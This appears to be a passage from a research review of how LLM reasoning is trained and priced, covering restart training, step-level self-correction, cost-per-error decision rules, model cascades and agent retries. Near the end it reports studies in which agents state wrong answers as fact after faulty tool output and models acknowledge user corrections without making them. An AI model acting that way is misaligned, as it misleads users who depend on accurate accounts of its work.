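Training with Re² raised the share of outputs containing a restart from 0.5% to over 30%. Wang and colleagues compared Re² with DAPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, using the same number of training tokens. Across five models, average accuracy on four math tests and GPQA was 2.7 to 5.8 points higher with Re². The models trained only on math, but four of the five also improved on GPQA, by 3.0 to 7.1 points. Each round of generating training attempts took 11% longer with Re².

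The accuracy gain comes partly from using extra tokens, since the model could restart until it produced an answer. When Wang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of samples and counted each restart as one, Re² could do worse with few samples, because restarts left fewer answers to vote on. It was consistently more accurate only above 64 samples. Accuracy improved most on questions that the DAPO model solved about half the time, rising from 51.2% to 81.7%. On questions the original model could never solve, the Re² model almost always asked to redo, which uses tokens without producing an answer.

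### Practicing on failed openings

Kim and colleagues taught a model to recover within the same chain of reasoning instead of restarting. They started from the observation that, as in DeepSeek's training, a model learns nothing from a question when every attempt succeeds. A model that solves a question 95% of the time will succeed on all 16 attempts in 44% of cases.

Researchers had R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answer 7,500 math questions 128 times each and selected the 2,147 questions that it got wrong between one and seven times. They took one wrong attempt at each and kept just enough of its opening that the model's chance of success when continuing from it was close to 50%. Training then started from these openings.

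Average accuracy on five math tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same questions reached 40.7%, and training on an equal number of harder questions reached 44.0%. Cutting every failed attempt in half reached 44.3% without a search for the right cut. The main drawback is that finding the rare failures took 960,000 attempts.

The trained model recovered better from wrong openings but made less use of correct ones:

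| | Question alone | After 30% of a wrong chain | After 30% of a correct chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on failed openings | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

The gain was 8.6 points after a wrong opening, and the loss was 4.8 points after a correct one. Extra doubt led to a similar trade-off in Theron's confidence experiment. Kim and colleagues tested only one small model, and only on math.

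### Correcting one step at a time

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses a finer-grained method, training a model in two stages to flag a wrong step as soon as it appears. In the first stage, the model is given a correct partial solution with one right and one wrong next step, and training makes the right one more probable. In the second, the wrong step is already in the text, and training favors a continuation that flags and corrects the error over one that builds on it. A variant adds GPT-4o's explanation of the error before the correction.

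One test question asks what percentage of the day a custodian spends cleaning if they work eight hours a day for five days and clean 80 classrooms at 15 minutes each. The original model calculated 250% and kept repeating it, even after writing that a percentage can't exceed 100%. The trained model also reached 250%, then found that it had divided by one day's hours instead of five days' and corrected the answer to 50%.

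Such successes were too rare to change the scores much. Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the two-stage training added 1.1 points on the MATH test and 0.7 on GSM8K, or 1.4 and 0.9 with explanations. The largest gain was 10.9 points on Chinese university entrance problems, where the first stage alone added 9.6. Gains on a set of 272 undergraduate science and engineering problems ranged from 0.2 to 8.8 points.

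Flagging more errors did not make Llama-3.1-8B more accurate on MATH. Two earlier correction methods flagged about half of the wrong steps but scored 48.5% and 48.7%, below the original model's 50.4%. The two-stage method flagged about a third and scored 51.0%, or 51.7% with explanations.

### Judges, subjects and tokens

Methods that abandon chains while answering usually need something to judge them. The training methods need a judge too, but only during training, when an answer key is available:

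| Method | Judge of correctness | Results outside math | Tokens when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | None | Gain on a mixed set, losses on GPQA | One full answer per vote |
| Pruned openings | Reward model | GPQA about equal to a full vote | About 71% fewer than 64 full answers |
| "Wait" | None | Little evidence | More |
| New turn | Small trained gate | GPQA up 13 to 19 points under a tight limit | 36% fewer than 32 full answers in one test |
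| Re² | Answer key in training | GPQA up in four of five models | More, because of restarts |
| Failed openings | Answer key in training | Not tested | No restarts or extra answers |
| Step-level correction | Labeled steps in training | Gains on undergraduate science | A few extra steps when correcting |

GPQA and the undergraduate problems also have answer keys, so results on them are weak evidence of how models handle essays or business advice. Voting is hard to apply to such tasks because two good essays never match word for word, and the rewards in Re² depend on a program that can mark an answer right or wrong.

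## When is more reasoning worth paying for?

More reasoning is worth paying for when the errors it prevents would cost more than the extra price and the extra waiting. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put all three in dollars. The full cost of a question is its price, plus the value of the time someone spends waiting, plus the cost of an error if the answer is wrong. Averaged over many questions, the slower answer is the better buy when

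$$E\,(a_r-a_q)>(p_r-p_q)+w\,(t_r-t_q)$$

Here $E$ is the cost of one error, $w$ is the value of a second of waiting, and $a$, $p$ and $t$ are the average accuracy, price and latency. The subscript $r$ marks the reasoned answer and $q$ the quick one.

Suppose a quick answer costs $0.002 and is right 90% of the time, while a reasoned one costs $0.04 and is right 94% of the time. Over 1,000 questions, reasoning costs $38 more and prevents 40 errors, which is $0.95 per error prevented. If the extra delay doesn't matter, reasoning is worth paying for when an error costs more than $0.95.

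Delay can matter far more than price. If the reasoned answer takes 30 seconds longer and the person waiting earns $30 an hour, each question loses another $0.25, and the break-even point rises to $7.20. The table shows the full cost per question:

| Cost of one error | Quick answer | Reasoned, nobody waiting | Reasoned, 30-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.012 | $0.046 | $0.296 |
| $1 | $0.102 | $0.100 | $0.350 |
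| $10 | $1.002 | $0.640 | $0.890 |
| $100 | $10.002 | $6.040 | $6.290 |

The break-even point also depends heavily on the gain in accuracy. If reasoning raised accuracy by one percentage point instead of four, and nobody was waiting for the answer, the break-even point would be $3.80. If it doesn't raise accuracy at all, as on many factual questions, it is never worth paying for, however expensive the errors are.

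### Cost per correct answer

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes a simpler measure, the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success. In the example, a correct answer costs $0.0022 from the quick model and $0.0426 from the reasoning model, so the quick model looks 19 times cheaper. That ratio stays the same whether an error costs a cent or a million dollars, because the measure leaves out what happens after a wrong answer.

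The measure also assumes that the user can retry until the answer is right, which isn't possible when the user can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. It further assumes that the retries are independent, and Zellinger and Thomson object to this. A model with 90% accuracy may be right every time on 90% of questions and wrong every time on the rest, in which case retrying those doesn't help.

### Putting a price on errors

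Someone who can't estimate $E$ exactly may only need to know whether it is above or below the break-even point. Zellinger and Thomson tested three reasoning models and three general-purpose ones on 500 of the hardest MATH problems. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to 10 times as long, but they made far fewer errors. The paper's detailed results show that, if delay doesn't matter, the reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.20. The abstract gives $0.01. Having a worker redo a five-minute task costs more than $0.20 at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

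When waiting was priced at up to $5 a minute, reasoning models were generally the better choice only if an error cost more than $10. At $10 a minute, that threshold rose to about $100.

For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of an error from malpractice claims. They assume an average payout of $500,000, a lawsuit for one diagnosis in 100,000, an error in one diagnosis in 100, and a genuine error behind two-thirds of lawsuits:

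$$E\approx 500{,}000\times\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.00001}{0.01}\approx \$333$$

The figure covers only the payout and leaves out harm to patients who never sue, so the real cost is higher. The payout alone is hundreds of times the price of almost any single answer.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that people automating meaningful work should usually use the most powerful model available. That is good advice for hard math, where the accuracy gap is wide. But the experiment compares unrelated models, so it can't show how much of the gap a user could close by increasing one model's reasoning.

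### Three extra seconds on a surgery exam

The oral surgery study, which earlier supplied o3's response times, is useful here because it measured speed and accuracy together. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* put 1,766 multiple-choice questions to a fast and a slow model from each of three companies. The last column below uses the decision rule to show how much an error must cost before the slow model is worth the wait, for someone earning $30 an hour and ignoring price:

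| Fast → slow model | Accuracy | Median seconds per question | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 81.4% → 87.3% | 0.2 → 2.1 | $0.27 |
| Copilot Quick → Copilot Deep | 77.9% → 81.7% | 0.2 → 3.0 | $0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% → 88.3% | 0.1 → 3.1 | $0.41 |

For a clinician or an exam writer, all three thresholds are low. In a live quiz, though, a three-second pause can break the rhythm. The researchers sent the questions in groups of ten, so a question sent alone would probably take longer than these times suggest. The two Copilot modes are the closest to a matched comparison, and they show the smallest gain.

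The gain also depended on the subject. o3 beat GPT-4o by 10 points on trauma but scored slightly lower on infection and pathology, where GPT-4o was already right 93% of the time. Differences among the six models were statistically significant in only 5 of the 12 subjects. There were 73 questions that no model answered correctly, many of them about a rare figure or a tiny anatomical detail.

### Cheaper ways to raise accuracy

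Before paying for longer reasoning, a buyer should check whether the model is missing information. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, 2026) compared longer thinking with fine-tuning, which trains a model further on medical material, and with adding a relevant document to the prompt as context.

They used Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and fine-tuned medical versions called MedGemma. These are general-purpose models, so the software lengthened their reasoning by prompting them to keep reflecting until they had written a minimum number of tokens. Without any supporting document, raising that minimum from 128 to 1,024 tokens increased the accuracy of the largest medical model, MedGemma 27B, from 58.1% to 80.1% on a set of 7,663 questions. Fine-tuning mattered too, as the ordinary Gemma 27B reached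 only 66.8%.

A second set of 1,000 questions came from medical research abstracts, so the researchers could test each question with and without the abstract that answers it:

| Model | Abstract in the prompt | Direct answer | At least 128 tokens | At least 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | No | 43.3% | 42.6% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma 27B | Yes | 74.7% | 76.1% | 70.1% |
| Gemma 4B | No | 24.2% | 25.4% | 40.1% |
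| Gemma 4B | Yes | 60.3% | 76.0% | 65.3% |

Adding the abstract raised the accuracy of direct answers by more than 30 points for both models. With the abstract, all five models scored 7 to 13 points lower at the longest reasoning setting than at their best one. In one such test, 13.2% of answers that were right at first became wrong as the model kept reasoning. The prompt told the models to consider alternatives and recheck their logic, which may explain part of the loss. The test also supplied exactly the right abstract every time, which a real search system won't do.

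Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula point out that the small Gemma 4B, with the abstract and brief reasoning, came within 1.4 points of MedGemma 27B's best score at about a tenth of the cost ($0.0001 per question instead of $0.0014). If the 1.4-point gap is real, the decision rule favors the larger model once an error costs more than about nine cents. Better reasons to choose the small model are that it runs on cheaper hardware and answers in about 3 seconds instead of 9. Nearly all of the larger model's cost is fine-tuning, spread over an assumed 20 million questions a year, so a smaller hospital would pay much more per question. None of the models passed a set of Israeli medical board questions, where the best scored 60.3% and the pass mark was 65%.

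Reasoning sometimes takes less computation than other ways of improving accuracy. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models on deciding which of two answers to a prompt was better. Turning on thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10.5 points for 1.8 times the computation, while adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised it by 4.5 points for 8.2 times the computation. Thinking probably added so little computation because a judge has to read a long prompt either way. On safety questions, a written checklist scored higher than thinking, at 95.3% against 87.7%, and used less computation.

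### Sending only the hard questions to a slow model

In a cascade, a fast model answers first and passes the questions on which it has low confidence to a reasoning model. This saves money and time on easy questions, but it depends on the fast model having low confidence when it is wrong.

Zellinger and Thomson tested cascades that used one of three general-purpose models before Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model. When delay had no price, sending every question straight to Qwen3 was generally better than using a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. When waiting was priced at $0.50 a minute, that threshold rose to $10. The cascade starting with Llama 3.1 405B was an exception, beating Qwen3 alone in most scenarios, even when an error cost $10,000. Llama 405B was less accurate on its own than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B but better at judging its own answers. It also graded all the answers in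 the experiment, which may have made its results look slightly better.

The same researchers, Zellinger and Thomson (2025), then added a human expert to the system in *Fail Fast, or Ask*. On 500 hard MATH problems, Llama 405B could answer, pass the problem to a reasoning model, or send it straight to the expert. The reasoning model also sent a problem to the expert whenever its chain of thought exceeded a length limit.

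Chain length was a useful sign of doubt for two of the three reasoning models. When Qwen3 skipped the 7.5% of problems with the longest chains, its error rate on the rest fell from about 3% to under 1%. When DeepSeek-R1 skipped 20%, its accuracy on the rest rose from 94% to 97%. The method did not help o3, possibly because OpenAI has optimized how long its models think. On average, o3 did take slightly longer over its wrong answers on the surgery exam, but an average difference can be too weak to identify individual errors. A length limit that works for one model therefore needs to be retested for each new model.

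When Llama went first and handled 60% of the problems without the reasoning model, latency fell by 37% with R1, 38% with Qwen3 and 23% with o3. Accuracy also fell but stayed above 90%; with R1, it went from 96% to 91%. These accuracy figures are averages over systems that send between 0% and 20% of problems to the expert, and they count only the problems the models answered.

The time saved was less than simple arithmetic predicts. Llama took 12.4 seconds per problem and R1 took 89.7, so sending 40% of problems on to R1 should take

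$$12.4+0.4\times 89.7\approx 48\ \text{seconds}$$

The measured saving implies about 57 seconds. Llama passes the harder problems on to R1, which takes longer on them. Zellinger and Thomson call this "latency drag."

The decision rule also applies to this system. With R1, it saves about 33 seconds and $0.04 per problem but adds about five errors per 100 problems. If time is worth $30 an hour, the combined saving is about $0.31 per problem, so the system is worth using only if an error costs less than about $6.

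Zellinger and Thomson assume that the expert is always right and answers instantly. A real expert might take five minutes per problem, which would cost $5 at $60 an hour. Sending 7.5% of Qwen3's problems to that expert would cost $37.50 per 100 problems and prevent about two errors. At roughly $20 per error prevented, this is cheap for a diagnosis but expensive for homework help.

A user who can't see the length of a model's reasoning can ask the same question several times and look for disagreement. In Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula's study, all five samples agreed on 15.3% of the questions that a majority vote got right, but on 0.7% of those it got wrong. Full agreement is therefore a good sign that an answer is right, but most right answers don't reach it and would still need checking.

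### A second model for coding agents

Switching to another model after a failure often doesn't help coding agents. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) studied seven models that had each attempted 500 software problems once. Of the 994 failures, 448 (45%) were on 64 problems that none of the seven models solved, so switching to another model in the group could not have rescued them.

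The best single model solved 76.8% of the problems, and 86.8% were solved by at least one model, so choosing the right model for each problem could gain up to ten points. Shi and Assunção trained a program to choose a model from the problem's description, but it gained only 0.4 points over always using the best one, and the margin of error included zero. Sending every failure to one fixed second model gained 6.9 points.

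Most of that gain comes from having a second attempt. Suppose model A solves a problem 70% of the time and model B 60%. Trying A and then B would succeed 88% of the time, but trying A twice would succeed 91%. In a smaller test with repeated runs of two older Llama models, luck from run to run accounted for 42% of the variation in results, while one model being especially suited to a problem accounted for under 5%.

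The 6.9-point gain comes from solving about 30% of the problems the best model failed, so each extra solved problem takes a little over three second attempts. If a run costs $1, that is about $3.40 per extra solved problem, which is little compared with the cost of a programmer's time. But this assumes the user knows which runs failed. Programs that predicted failure from an agent's partial work were not measurably better than predictions based only on the problem's difficulty and the model used. A user should therefore decide when to retry by checking the finished work, for example with a test suite.

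### Starting again after an early mistake

Most methods for recovering from early errors need control over the model's hidden reasoning, which users of the leading closed models don't have, but these users can still decide what the model reads next. When a conversation has gone wrong, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) recommends asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then opening a new conversation. According to *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025), that research found models performed 39% worse on average when they received a task's requirements over several turns instead of all at once.

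A model is less likely to correct a mistake when it reviews its answer in the same conversation, because of the blind spot Tsui measured for errors in a model's own output. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore proposes reviewing the answer in a separate session, so that the model reads it as someone else's work.

A model can acknowledge a correction without making it. In the coding tasks of *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), models acknowledged 93.5% of the user's corrections but changed their work accordingly in 86.4% of cases. On writing tasks, they made revisions more often than they acknowledged corrections. The user needs to check the revised work itself.

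Removing earlier reasoning helps a model drop a wrong answer, but doesn't ensure that it finds the right one. *AhaPro* (2026) tested this on picture puzzles with two Qwen models. When their earlier reasoning was removed but the picture and evidence remained, the models kept a wrong answer 32 to 39 percentage points less often. However, they corrected only slightly more puzzles, and they made more errors on puzzles they had been getting right. Removing earlier reasoning is therefore a good response to a known failure, but it shouldn't be routine when the work seems to be going well.

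A restart can also throw away useful information. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, had a model play a guessing game in which it sometimes misread an answer. After a wrong guess, starting from nothing took 64 more turns on average, compared with 10 to 16 for methods that kept the earlier answers and checked suspicious ones. When users had needs they could restate quickly, such as a cheap hotel in the east of a city, a restart took 3.2 turns and beat all the simple checking methods. Carrying a summary into the new conversation gives the user most of the benefits of both restarting and keeping earlier information.

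The user should read that summary before reusing it, because a summary by the same model may repeat the misreading. Morosini and colleagues found that a small model was bad at locating its own misreadings, and that using a separate program to score each earlier interpretation cut the cost of recovery by 41%.

Catching the mistake before a long run starts costs even less. A user can ask the model to restate the task, list its assumptions and propose a first step in a few lines at low effort. That would expose a misread question or an unexamined premise like the one in the car-wash example. The planted-error experiments suggest that a correct restatement also helps a model recover from later distractions.

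### Wrong results from tools

An agent can also start badly because a tool returns the wrong information. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) changed one input in an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value. Of 516 tasks that succeeded without the change, 286 (55%) failed with it. In 157 of those failures, the agent never repeated the call with the correct input.

Faulty tools do similar damage. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents 2,100 times with faulty tools. Depending on the agent, they recovered and answered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs, and stated a wrong answer as fact in 6% to 26%. Typically the agent accepted the bad data at once and built on it. A monitor that compared the agent's claims with the tools' output and told the agent what to fix raised correct recoveries from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut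 confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%.

More reasoning alone may not stop agents from trusting wrong tool results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), agents adopted wrong results even when they had answered correctly without the tool. Some questioned the result in their reasoning but still passed it on without a warning. Instructing agents to verify results reduced the problem and did little harm when the tool was right.

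Error messages can be wrong as well. If a payment goes through but the agent receives a timeout, a retry can charge the customer twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking whether an action has already taken effect before repeating it.

### Testing settings on one's own work

Published results can suggest where to start, but buyers have to measure the gain in the decision rule on their own tasks. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared 151 combinations of model and benchmark and found that reasoning gave good returns on math competitions and programming but poor ones on knowledge tests. Thinking tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of a reasoning run, so the effort setting controls most of the cost.

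Wani and colleagues' score divides the gain in percentage points by the factor by which token use rises, and counts anything above 1 as efficient. If the reasoned answer in the earlier example uses 20 times as many tokens, it scores 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, which counts as inefficient even when each error costs $100. Like cost per correct answer, the default threshold ignores the cost of errors, though they note that users can adjust it. Wani and colleagues work for Lenovo, which sells servers. Their estimate that some models run up to 26 times more cheaply on a company's own hardware assumes that the machines stay busy.

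They sensibly suggest starting at medium or high effort, measuring the gain from the next level up, and moving up only if that gain justifies the cost. The top level sometimes lowered accuracy. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 1.7 points lower on GPQA at max than at high, but that is about three of GPQA's 198 questions. The evidence that the top level helps little or not at all is therefore stronger than the evidence that it hurts.

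A buyer's own test can mislead in the same way if it is too small. To detect a rise in accuracy from 90% to 94% in 80% of tests, a buyer needs about 700 questions per setting if each setting gets different questions. Giving both settings the same questions reduces this to about 500, assuming that reasoning corrects 7% of all answers and turns 3% from right to wrong. The buyer should run each question several times, because the same prompt can produce very different answers and bills, and should record the average bill, because the model with the lower list price can cost more to use.

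The test is easier when errors are expensive. If an error costs $100 and nobody is waiting for the answer, the reasoned answer in the example pays for itself with a gain of 0.04 points, so the test mainly has to rule out that reasoning makes the answers worse. The test needs repeating with each new model, because the same effort label can mean a different amount of thinking, and a signal such as chain length may stop working.
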